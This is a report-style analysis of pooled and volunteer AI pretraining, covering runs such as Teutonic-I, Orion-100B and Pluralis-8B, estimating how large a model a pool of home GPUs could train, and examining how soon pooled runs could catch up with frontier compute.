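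The contest started with a model of 0.9 billion parameters. After completing a run at about that size, the subnet moved on to 3.3 billion, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. A contest from June to August 2026 produced the model described in Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, which has 8.6 billion parameters despite its name. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a planned successor with 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active for each token. When greyAll described it, its parameters were still random starting values.

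Such a contest pools ideas more than computing power. One participant trains each challenger on their own machines, so the model can be no larger than those machines can handle. Most of the computing also goes to waste, because only 203 of the 2,163 challenges succeeded. But participants don't have to exchange updates every few minutes, and they have a strong reason to find better data and methods.

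Teutonic-I beat Covenant-72B on 10 of 11 tests with less than an eighth as many parameters. Dendrite Holdings doesn't name the datasets or report any check for test questions in the training text, so the scores may be too high. Even so, such a large lead for the smaller model is another reason not to use test scores to measure how well pooling works.

### Orion-100B

Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was trained with about a seven-hundredth of the compute. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages and ran three copies of it, with one A100 for each stage of each copy. It rented the 48 chips from several providers, in five data centres in the United States. The run was a test of methods for pooled training, but no outside owner could join it.

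Cruz reports that utilisation averaged 30.8% while the model was training, or about 65% of the speed of the same chips in one data centre. Each training period lasted about 100 minutes, and the copies then spent an average of 22 minutes exchanging their parameters. Including those pauses, utilisation was about 25%, and the run reached a little over half the normal data-centre speed. Cruz expects longer training periods to remove most of the loss from these pauses, though they could reduce the model's quality.

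The run stopped after about two days because of the cost, having processed 1.1 billion tokens. A compute-optimal run for 100 billion parameters needs about 2 trillion, which would take seven years at Orion's speed of 9,000 tokens per second. Renting all 48 chips for that long would cost about $3.7 million at the lowest price of $1.25 an hour each. The test is good evidence that the software can handle a model of this size, but it doesn't show how good the finished model would be.

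Other demonstrations have gone further only in parameter count. Victor, in *Bittensor This Week*, reports that Jon Durbin of Chutes, another Bittensor project, demonstrated training a 176-billion-parameter model on four nodes connected over the internet.

### Runs on home computers

Pluralis has done the most to bring gaming cards into pretraining. It says its Node0-7.5B run used more than 1,700 consumer-grade GPUs around the world. Participants needed a card with at least 16 GB of memory, and at most 13% of the computers in Steam's January 2026 survey had one.

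Node0 used many cards but did only about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP of training. That would take 1,700 cards less than a day at the average speed estimated for desktop gaming cards and a utilisation of 0.3. The run almost certainly lasted longer, so either most of the cards took part only briefly or they spent most of their time waiting.

Not all of the machines were in people's homes. *Pluralis Node0-7.5B*, a guide from the cloud company Spheron, explains how to join the run with a rented GPU, and Pluralis says its runs combine home machines with cloud computers and GPUs from rental marketplaces.

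#### Pluralis-8B

In the next, much larger run, 330 contributor nodes trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. Avraham and colleagues put the compute at 3.1 × 10²² FLOP, somewhat more than the 6ND rule gives. The software divided the model into seven stages and gave each machine one, so no contributor held the whole model.

Pluralis ran the first 5,000 of roughly 60,000 steps on its own machines. After that, it used 44 machines in total, running the first and last stages alone and keeping four machines in each of the other five. Only Pluralis's machines averaged the contributors' parameters, because a home computer that dropped out during averaging would have spoiled part of the result for everyone. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and could not have worked without Pluralis's machines.

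Early in the project, Pluralis's public dashboard showed contributors supplying only 8% of the computing power. Their share probably rose later. The dashboard showed a combined peak of 28,400 trillion FLOP/s, while the speed and efficiency that Avraham and colleagues report imply about 40,000 trillion for the whole run. If Pluralis's own computing power stayed the same and contributors supplied the rest, they provided about a third of the total, equivalent to fewer than 90 RTX 4090s running at once.

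Join and departure records also suggest that the pool was small. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times, which would leave about 60 connected at the end if both counts refer only to contributors. On this rough estimate, contributors did about 9 × 10²¹ FLOP of training, a fiftieth of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

The entry requirements excluded many homes. Pluralis settled on a connection of 200 Mbps, more than three times the typical home upload speed that Epoch AI gives. A newcomer also had to catch up, since the model had moved on while it was downloading its stage:

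1. For 400 steps, the machine only received averaged parameters and did no training.
2. For another 100 steps, it trained on real text to build up AdamW's running averages, but its results didn't count.
3. After that, it became a full participant.

A step took about 58 seconds on average, so catching up took about eight hours. A machine that left and rejoined had to catch up again. A PC that was available for 13 hours a day, and whose owner shut down the program every evening to play games, would contribute only about five hours of useful work a day.

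Within these limits, the system processed 63% as many tokens as data-centre H100s with the same peak speed would have, and the model's final loss was close to that of a comparison run in a data centre. The gap in loss was smaller than one would expect from Aboudib and colleagues' tests of an earlier version of the Pluralis compression method, although the two comparisons may have used different baselines. In smaller tests with about 1 billion parameters, training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others. Quality fell only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

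In September 2026, Pluralis used a 13-billion-parameter model to test software that sends data directly between participants' machines. In the earlier Pluralis-8B run, data had passed through central computers.

#### Train at Home and CrowdGPT

Macrocosmos also runs Train at Home, which uses the same basic technology as Orion-100B on people's own computers. Cruz calls it a working demonstration but says it needs more development before its speed and training quality are acceptable. Earlier, in June 2025, Macrocosmos invited anyone to help train a 15-billion-parameter model in five stages, but the system failed almost immediately because of overload and deliberate attacks. The company then spent most of a year on a model a tenth of that size.

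CrowdGPT, which started in December 2026, is closer to the original idea of volunteer computing, but it is tiny. Its published starting model takes up about 1 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so it has roughly half a billion parameters. The project showed eight contributors, and its server crashed when new users arrived. A single RTX 4090 could do the compute-optimal training for a model of this size in about a week.

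## How large a model could a realistic pool train?

In a hundred days, a pool with as many graphics cards as Folding@home had at its peak could at best match a data-centre run for a model of about 190 billion parameters. If home connections leave the cards idle as much as seems likely, the figure falls to between 70 and 100 billion. The compression that makes such a pool possible may also harm the model, which could lower the figure to between 20 and 40 billion. These figures are this report's own estimates, not published findings.

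### The base case

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cards | 280,000 | Folding@home's three-day peak |
| Peak speed per card | 40 trillion FLOP/s | Average desktop gaming card |
| Utilisation | 30% | Epoch AI's usual figure for language models |
| Availability | 50% | Committed volunteers |
| Duration | 100 days | 8.64 million seconds |

Multiplying these gives the arithmetic that the pool would perform:

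**280,000 × 40 trillion × 0.3 × 0.5 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The next step is to divide by the efficiency penalty, and here the calculation goes round in a circle. The penalty depends on how many copies of the model the pool trains. The number of copies depends on how many cards each copy fills, and so on the size of the model, which is the unknown. The way out is to guess a size, work out the result and use it as the next guess. Starting from 100 billion parameters:

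1. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy needs 1,600 GB, or 133 cards with 12 GB each.
2. About 140,000 cards are online at any time, enough for 1,050 copies.
3. On Epoch AI's trend, 1,050 copies carry a penalty of 3.9.
4. That leaves 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful compute. By the rule N = √(C / 120), this is enough for 177 billion parameters.

Repeating the calculation from 177 billion parameters gives 187 billion, and the next round gives 188 billion, after which the result barely changes. At that size, one copy of the model fills about 250 cards, the pool holds about 560 copies, the penalty is 3.4, and the useful compute is 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

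The first guess hardly matters because the feedback is weak. Doubling the model's size halves the number of copies, but this lowers the penalty by only 13%, which allows a model just 7% larger. A single formula gives the same answer:

**N = (C ÷ (120 × K^0.195))^0.554**

Here C is the compute before the penalty, and K is the number of parameters that all the online cards together could hold, which is 105 trillion in this case.

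### Why 190 billion is too optimistic

The cards themselves are fast enough. Schultheis and Alistarh trained a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit arithmetic at 900 tokens per second on an RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range card, and at 2,700 on an RTX 4090. By the 6ND rule, those rates equal 38 and 113 trillion useful FLOP/s. The base case assumes 12 trillion per card, so it already allows for cards spending much of their time waiting.

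It may not allow for enough. The highest utilisation measured for a model split between distant machines is 30.8%, which Cruz reports for Orion-100B. That model was split into 16 stages of data-centre chips on fast connections, while the base case has 250 stages on home internet connections.

Pluralis-8B is a closer comparison. Avraham and colleagues measured 24% utilisation overall, and 19 to 22% in the five stages that outsiders could join. But few of the machines resembled an ordinary gaming PC. Contributors needed a graphics card with at least 24 GB of memory, and the median machine had 504 GB of main memory and a download speed of 703 Mbps. Fast cards on slow connections still spent 1.5 to 1.9 times as long waiting for data as computing. The project required 200 Mbps because in earlier tests at 50 and 100 Mbps, which are closer to home speeds, machines more often failed to finish averaging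 their parameters.

Going from seven stages to 250 would cause further trouble:

- **Layers don't fit.** A model of 190 billion parameters might have about 110 layers, each 12,000 values wide. Training one such layer takes about 28 GB, so a 12 GB card can't hold it.
- **Every stage adds a delay.** In the Pluralis system, each piece of text returns to a coordinating program between stages. Avraham and colleagues note that these round trips grow in proportion to the number of stages. Smaller stages also finish sooner, which leaves less time to send data in the background.
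- **The pipeline needs a great deal of text at once.** Pluralis-8B kept 745 sequences of 4,096 tokens in progress to occupy about 100 machines. At the same ratio, 140,000 cards would need 4.3 billion tokens in progress, 68 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used per training step. The pool could process about 13 trillion tokens in a hundred days, or only 3,000 such loads. DeepSeek-V3 took 235,000 steps.

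Using the PCs' main memory would solve the first problem and ease the second. If each PC held 7 billion parameters, as in Schultheis and Alistarh's tests, a copy would need only about 21 PCs. But the pool would then hold 6,700 copies, the penalty would rise to 5.6 and the model would shrink to 147 billion parameters. Most volunteers' PCs would also have too little memory.

Avraham and colleagues expect slow connections to matter less as models grow, and SWARM's design is based on the same assumption. The bandwidth figures support this. An average card holding 0.75 billion parameters would compute for 0.38 milliseconds per token and, with hundredfold compression, send data for about 0.06 milliseconds. But the argument is weaker for gaming cards than for large ones, because with limited memory a growing model must be split into more stages, which they acknowledge cancels part of the gain.

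Nobody has measured a pipeline of hundreds of home computers. A utilisation of 5 to 10% seems a reasonable guess, well below what Pluralis achieved with better machines and far fewer stages:

| Utilisation | Compute before penalty (FLOP) | Copies | Penalty | Useful compute (FLOP) | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 560 | 3.4 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 188 billion |
| 10% | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 1,030 | 3.9 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 102 billion |
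| 5% | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 1,510 | 4.2 | 5.8 × 10²³ | 70 billion |

None of these rows accounts for the quality lost by compressing the activations. The data-centre run that Pluralis-8B nearly matched used the same compression, so the match doesn't show how much quality is lost. If making up for that loss takes five to ten times the compute, as the ResBM tests suggest, the base case falls to between 52 and 77 billion parameters. If utilisation is also 5 to 10%, it falls to between 20 and 42 billion.

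### Smaller and larger pools

In the next table, only the number of cards changes. The normal year is the year before the pandemic. The 5 to 10% column uses the lower utilisation, and no column includes a loss from compressing activations.

| Pool | Cards | Useful compute at 30% (FLOP) | Model at 30% | Model at 5–10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home in a normal year | 26,000 | 5.1 × 10²³ | 65 billion | 24–35 billion |
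| Folding@home at its peak | 280,000 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 188 billion | 70–102 billion |
| 1% of the world's consumer GPUs | 2.2 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 470 billion | 170–250 billion |
| A fleet the size of Ethereum's | 17 million | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 trillion | 430–640 billion |
| 10% of the world's consumer GPUs | 22 million | 2.0 × 10²⁶ | 1.3 trillion | 480–710 billion |

The last three rows are much less reliable than the first two. They assume between 1,700 and 6,200 copies, each spread over 600 to 1,700 cards, and no experiment has come close to that many copies or that many cards per copy. The Pluralis-8B run admitted about 60 contributors at a time, and opening it to them made lookups, which machines use to find each other, nine to ten times slower.

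The cards Ethereum miners actually used averaged about 25 trillion FLOP/s rather than 40, but they ran day and night instead of half the time, so the two differences roughly cancel out. The miners' poor motherboards and internet connections would slow training.

### Electricity and cost

A typical gaming card draws 180 watts and the rest of the PC about 80, so a machine that works half the time for a hundred days uses 312 kilowatt-hours. The electricity bills below are based on a price of 10 to 28 cents per kilowatt-hour. The rental figures are based on Salad's rate of 24 cents an hour for an RTX 4090, scaled down in proportion to speed, which gives 5.8 cents an hour for an average card.

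| Pool | Average power | Electricity used | Electricity bill | Rent instead of volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home in a normal year | 3 MW | 8 GWh | $0.8–2.3 million | $1.8 million |
| Folding@home at its peak | 36 MW | 87 GWh | $9–24 million | $20 million |
| 1% of the world's consumer GPUs | 280 MW | 670 GWh | $67–190 million | $150 million |
| A fleet the size of Ethereum's | 2.2 GW | 5,300 GWh | $530 million–1.5 billion | $1.2 billion |
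| 10% of the world's consumer GPUs | 2.8 GW | 6,700 GWh | $670 million–1.9 billion | $1.5 billion |

The electricity bills would be somewhat lower if the cards spent much of their time waiting. The rents would be higher, because no marketplace could supply the larger pools at today's prices. At 28 cents per kilowatt-hour, the rent for an average card wouldn't cover its owner's electricity.

A data centre could do the base case's useful work with about 1,650 H100s running for a hundred days at 30% utilisation. Renting them at $2.70 an hour each would cost $11 million. The volunteers would spend about that much on electricity, or up to twice as much where power is expensive. If the pool ran at 10% utilisation, 490 H100s costing $3 million could match it. Asking 280,000 people for $40 each would raise the money for the base case, so a volunteer pool makes economic sense only if people are more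 willing to lend a computer than to donate money.

### How many cards a given run needs

The equation can also be solved for the number of cards needed for a chosen amount of training. The targets below count either the arithmetic the machines perform or the effective amount after the penalty.

| Target in 100 days | Cards at 30% utilisation | Cards at 10% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP performed | 190,000 | 580,000 |
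| Worth 10²⁵ FLOP in a data centre | 730,000 | 2.9 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP performed | 1.9 million | 5.8 million |
| Worth 10²⁶ FLOP in a data centre | 9.7 million | 38 million |

At 30% utilisation, Folding@home's peak computing power would have been enough for the first target. The last target would take more than one in six of the world's gaming cards and laptops, which is over twice as many cards as ever mined Ethereum.

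A pool can also run for longer. The base-case pool would match a 10²⁵ FLOP data-centre run after about 218 days. Finishing in 100 days would take 2.6 times as many cards. Running longer helps more than adding machines because it doesn't add more copies of the model, but keeping volunteers for seven months is difficult.

### Which factor matters most

Each row of this table changes one input of the base case and leaves the rest alone.

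| Input | Range | Model size (billions of parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cards | 26,000 to 17 million | 65 to 1,170 |
| Compute lost to compressing activations | tenfold to none | 52 to 188 |
| Duration | 30 to 300 days | 96 to 345 |
| Utilisation | 5 to 30% | 70 to 188 |
| Efficiency penalty | 10 to 2 | 110 to 246 |
| Average peak speed | 30 to 50 trillion FLOP/s | 160 to 213 |
| Availability | 33 to 60% | 157 to 204 |
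| Memory per card | 24 to 8 GB | 174 to 196 |

The number of cards matters most because it is so uncertain. Ten times as many cards would allow a model only 2.8 times as large, but plausible card counts span a factor of 650. The connections between cards matter next most, because slow links lower utilisation and make compression necessary. Better estimates of average speed or hours online would change the result little.

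In the last row, less memory gives a larger model because, in the formula, cards with less memory hold fewer copies, which lowers the penalty. But the formula ignores that longer pipelines reduce utilisation, so in practice more memory would almost certainly help.

The fitted formula of Charles and colleagues gives a penalty of 4.4 for 560 copies instead of 3.4, which would reduce the base case to about 160 billion parameters. The penalty is clearly higher for small models. In *LACCO* (2026), going from 2 to 16 copies of a 134-million-parameter model raised DiLoCo's loss by 7%. Making up for that would take about four times the compute, while Epoch AI's trend gives 1.5 times for the same eightfold increase in copies.

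Large models seem to do better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that training with eight copies matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. Benchmarks are a coarser measure than loss, and eight copies are very few, but the result makes a penalty of 3 or 4 fairly believable for a model of 100 billion parameters or more.

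### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its parameters in memory, even though it uses only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token. One copy would fill about 900 cards with 12 GB each, so the base-case pool could hold 156 copies. The penalty would fall to 2.7, leaving 5.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful compute. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so in theory the pool could repeat that pretraining in about 60 days.

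The connections would probably prevent this. Each card would use only about one in 18 of its stored parameters for a given token, so it would finish computing in 0.02 milliseconds. Sending the results on at 60 Mbps, with hundredfold compression, would take 0.04 milliseconds. Even if the cards could compute and send at the same time without interruption, they would be idle almost half the time, and the run would take nearly twice as long before counting any other delays. So a mixture of experts raises the number of parameters a pool can train but makes slow uploads a bottleneck again.

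Merging separately trained copies doesn't seem to be a special problem for mixture-of-experts models. In the Decoupled DiLoCo tests, training eight copies and merging them worked about as well as ordinary training for models that use 2.8 and 3.8 billion parameters per token.

### A small model trained on more text

The pool could instead train a model small enough for every PC to hold a whole copy. This removes the pipeline, the compressed activations and most of the waiting, and the estimate can use measured speeds instead of an assumed utilisation.

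A 7-billion-parameter model fits on a 16 GB card with help from main memory. About 11% of gaming PCs have such a card, so about 31,000 of the 280,000 volunteers could join, and about 15,400 would be online at once. If each matched the RTX 5060 Ti's measured 900 tokens per second, together they would process 120 trillion tokens in a hundred days, using 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On Epoch AI's trend, the penalty for training 15,400 copies reduces this by a factor of about 6.5, to 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP of useful compute. That is slightly more than LLaMA-3 8B took to train.

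This is a best case, because many of those PCs would have too little main memory. The pool could also run short of text. FineWeb, the web collection Pluralis drew its training text from, contains 15 trillion tokens, so the pool would have to go through a collection of that size eight times.

It is also unclear whether the penalty holds for such long training. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo behaved similarly with up to 16 times the compute-optimal amount of text, but they tested at most four copies of the model. The 7-billion-parameter run would train on the equivalent of about 130 times the compute-optimal amount, with thousands of copies. Still, that run relies on software that already works on gaming cards, whereas the 190-billion-parameter run needs a pipeline that nobody has built.

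## Could pooled training catch up with frontier runs, and when?

Pooled training probably won't catch up with frontier runs this decade, and a pool of home computers almost certainly won't. The largest pooled run described so far, Covenant-72B, used roughly a two-hundredth of the compute that leading models of 2026 may need, and pooled runs have recently grown no faster than frontier runs. A pool could still match the abilities of today's best models within several years, because better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, but frontier models will have improved further by then.

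### Epoch AI's projection

The best-known forecast, published by Epoch AI in December 2025, is that pooled runs would catch up with frontier runs in five and a half years if both trends held. Epoch found that the compute of the largest pooled runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while that of frontier runs had recently grown about 5-fold a year. The largest pooled runs still used only about a thousandth of the compute used to train models such as xAI's Grok 4.

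The calculation is easy to repeat. With pools growing 20 times a year and the frontier 5 times, the gap shrinks by a factor of 4 each year:

**years to catch up = log(gap) ÷ log(pool growth ÷ frontier growth) = log(1,000) ÷ log(4) ≈ 5.0**

That moves the date from mid-2031 to the end of 2030. The extra half-year is probably due to rounding, since a gap of 2,000 gives five and a half years. The growth rate is a bigger source of doubt. A 600,000-fold increase works out to 20 times a year over about four and a half years, but only 14 times a year over five. At that slower rate, catching up would take more than six and a half years.

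The early growth also started from almost nothing. Consilience 40B, the largest finished pooled run in Epoch AI's comparison, used about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by the 600,000-fold growth gives a starting point of roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which a single RTX 4090 could do in under three hours. Going from a small demonstration to a few dozen rented servers costs a few million dollars, but the next few steps of the same size would cost billions.

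The trend lines also meet at an implausibly high level of compute. The frontier is at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times Consilience's compute, and five more years of fivefold annual growth would bring it to about 10³⁰. All the world's gaming cards and laptops, running nonstop for a hundred days, could do about 2 × 10²⁸, so the pool would run out of home computers to add long before the lines met.

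### How large could a pool become?

Epoch AI didn't rely on the trend alone. It also looked for a ceiling on pool size, using three comparisons.

The first is Folding@home, which at its peak of 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days, similar to what GPT-4 or Llama 3 took. This assumes that the network held its peak speed, which is itself inflated, for the whole hundred days. But the speed also leaves out the fast 16-bit arithmetic that gaming cards use for training, so the errors partly cancel. The base case in the previous section, which has the same number of cards, comes to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the efficiency penalty and 4.2 × 10²⁴ after it. With slow home connections, the useful amount falls to between 0.6 and 1.3 × 10²⁴. Epoch AI's figure therefore overstates what volunteers could achieve by a factor of about 5 at best, and perhaps more than 30.

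The second comparison is with Bitcoin, whose network made about 943 quintillion (943 × 10¹⁸) guesses per second. A mining company put the cost of new machines and buildings at $30 million for each quintillion, so the network's equipment was worth about $28 billion, which Epoch AI rounds to $30 billion. That much money could buy an AI data centre drawing about a gigawatt, which could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

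But this comparison measures capital, and Bitcoin's chips can't train models because they can only make the guesses that mining requires. It only shows that a network without a central owner can attract tens of billions of dollars of investment if it pays well enough. The training figure also assumes that the chips are in one building, with no efficiency penalty and no home internet connections. Ethereum is a better comparison, because people mined it with graphics cards that can train models. Under favourable assumptions, a fleet of that size could do the equivalent of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a data centre, a twentieth of the Bitcoin figure, and considerably less over home connections.

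Idle data-centre chips are the third source and, in theory, the most promising. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide, while the largest single sites each had around 300,000. Borrowing 2% of the worldwide total for a hundred days at 30% utilisation would provide about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Few of these chips seem to be idle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers used less than half of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Other companies were probably using much of the rest to recommend videos, generate images or run open-weight models. Supply was tight in 2026, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30%. An owner with spare chips can therefore rent them out, and a pool would have to match the market price.

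From the first two comparisons, Epoch AI concluded that pooled networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. With longer runs, training compute could increase 50- to 5,000-fold, which it said would sustain the current growth rate for three to six years. That duration looks wrong. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, pools would use up a 50-fold margin in 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold margin in 2.8. The published range instead fits growth of fourfold a year, the rate at which pools are closing the gap with frontier runs. It would be right only if the ceilings on pooled training also rose fivefold a year.

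Epoch AI also seems to have overestimated how fast pools were running. It estimated that Covenant AI's network, then the largest, had an effective speed of 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. At that speed, the network would have finished training Covenant-72B in six days, but the run took six months. The work the nodes did per round implies a speed of about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, roughly 4,000 times slower than the data centre.

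Both corrections support Epoch AI's conclusion that pools are unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. Epoch AI bases this conclusion on a shortage of chips, and is optimistic about bandwidth. INTELLECT-1 used only fairly simple ways to reduce traffic. Epoch AI calculates that heavier compression would allow a model 8 times as large, and so about 64 times the compute. Exchanging updates while training continues would allow another fourfold increase in compute. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10²² FLOP to about 1.5 × 10²⁵, though on servers with H100s rather than on gaming PCs.

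### How fast pools have grown since

Covenant-72B, which finished in March 2026, used about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 8 times as much as INTELLECT-1 used 16 months earlier, which works out at a growth rate of

**8^(12 ÷ 16) ≈ 4.8 times a year**

This is about the same as Epoch AI's rate for the frontier, so the gap would not close at this pace. If pools had grown 20-fold a year since INTELLECT-1, someone would have finished a run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by March and one of more than 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December.

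The best-known pooled runs since March have been smaller, and the trillion-parameter run planned for Bittensor seems not to have happened. If no other pool has finished a larger run, the size of the largest pooled run has grown less than threefold a year on average since INTELLECT-1.

Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, and one rich sponsor could change it quickly. Renting the servers for Covenant-72B would have cost only about $2.3 million. A single donation has already made a much larger open run possible, though with all the chips in one place. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, and 18 trillion tokens of training data. A foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing.

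Marin's run takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6ND rule. 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ for slightly more text, over about three months. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's compute. The run uses 11 racks of 72 GPUs each, or 792 GPUs. Under favourable assumptions, 280,000 volunteers' gaming cards could do only about one and a half times as much useful work as those 792 GPUs in a similar period.

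### How much compute do frontier runs use?

AI companies rarely publish their training compute, so Epoch AI had to estimate it for Grok 4. Anthropic disclosed some details about its training in December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) presented the company's record of pretraining loss. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that set new performance records.

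A run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B's training did, a smaller gap than the thousandfold one Epoch AI reported. Many of the Claude models used considerably less than the limit, so the gap to them would be smaller still. But Covenant-72B lost some of its compute to the efficiency penalty. Epoch AI's trend gives a penalty factor of 1.7 for about 17 copies of the model, which widens the gap in useful compute to about 360 times.

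"Most" may also leave out the models that matter here. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Vladimir Nesov replies that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. He assumes about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0 and guesses 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the company's next big pretraining run. These are an outsider's guesses based on prices and hardware, but they fit what Anthropic disclosed.

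| Run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Marin, an open run in one place | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 6 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10²⁶ | under 210 |
| Fable 5.0 (Nesov's guess) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 600 |
| Anthropic's next large run (Nesov's guess) | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 3,000 |

A company also does far more computing than its final runs require, because it tests ideas on smaller models, abandons runs that go wrong and generates training data. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the disclosure, reports that Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, for reasons like these.

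*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At $2.70 an hour for an H100 and 30% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $250 million. That is about a fortieth of the quarter's spending, although much of the rest goes on answering customers' requests. A pool can avoid some research costs by copying published methods, but it can't copy methods that the leading labs keep secret.

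### How long catching up would take now

The frontier's growth rate has become harder to measure because companies disclose so little about individual training runs, but their hardware is easier to track. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold growth a year.

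The table applies the catch-up formula to different combinations of rates, starting from December 2026.

| Scenario | Gap | Pools' yearly growth | Frontier's yearly growth | Years to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's growth rates, with the smaller gap | 200 | 20× | 5× | 3.8 |
| Pools at their recent rate | 200 | 5× | 5× | never |
| Frontier runs grow as fast as the largest data centre | 200 | 5× | 3.3× | 13 |
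| The same, measured from Nesov's guess for Fable | 600 | 5× | 3.3× | 15 |
| Frontier runs stay at 10²⁶ FLOP | 200 | 5× | none | 3.3 |

Pools would reach the frontier in 2030 at the growth rate in the first row, but they have not grown that fast since INTELLECT-1. The second and third rows are closer to what has happened recently.

The last row is more plausible than it looks. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run, because research is becoming so productive. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down could have a similar effect. Anthropic has already postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Even so, a pool would need nearly 10 million gaming cards to do the equivalent of 10²⁶ FLOP in a hundred days, and about four times as many with slower connections.

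The leaders' growth may also slow because they run short of chips. Anthropic and OpenAI together probably had 15 to 20% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's simple illustration supposes that their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold. Within five years they would hold about 80% of the world's total and could no longer grow faster than that total. Sustaining their fourfold growth after that would require the industry to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

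This would slow the frontier, but it would hardly help pools that use data-centre chips, because those chips would become even scarcer and more expensive. Gaming cards compete for the same memory, and analysts expect fewer of them to ship in the coming years. A slowdown would therefore help pools catch up mainly if they can use the gaming cards people already own.

### What better methods change

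A pool doesn't have to match the leaders' compute to match what their models could do a few years earlier. Better architectures, cleaner data and improved training methods all reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability. This is known as algorithmic progress, and estimates of its speed differ widely:

- An older study, which covered pretraining from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed fell about threefold a year.
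- Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and benchmarks on one scale and arrived at about sixfold a year.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a 16- to 60-fold fall each year between 2023 and 2025, counting improvements after pretraining as well.

The highest estimates may depend heavily on a few models, such as Grok 3, that used unusually large amounts of compute for their ability. Later models could then match them with less compute, even without a major advance in method. Threefold to sixfold seems a safer range for planning.

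The next table shows how many years it would be before a pool of fixed size could match a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. The first pool has Covenant-72B's compute. The second is the optimistic volunteer pool with 280,000 cards, which supplies 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP of useful compute.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Covenant-72B's compute | 280,000 volunteers' cards |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.9 years | 2.9 years |
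| 6-fold | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 16-fold | 1.9 years | 1.1 years |
| 60-fold | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |

A growing pool would reach the target in this table sooner. But that target is fixed, and the leading developers can apply the same improvements to far more compute. If everyone's methods improve sixfold in a year, a 200-fold gap in compute is still 200-fold at the end of the year.

Some improvements widen the gap because they help large runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to the transformer, the design behind most current language models. The switch was equivalent to having 6 times the compute at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times at 10¹⁷ FLOP, and researchers extrapolate to about 91 times at the scale of the first transformers in 2017. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent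 algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that such innovations may help small runs little or even harm them. A pool that copies a leading company's recipe at a two-hundredth of the scale may therefore benefit less from it than the company does.

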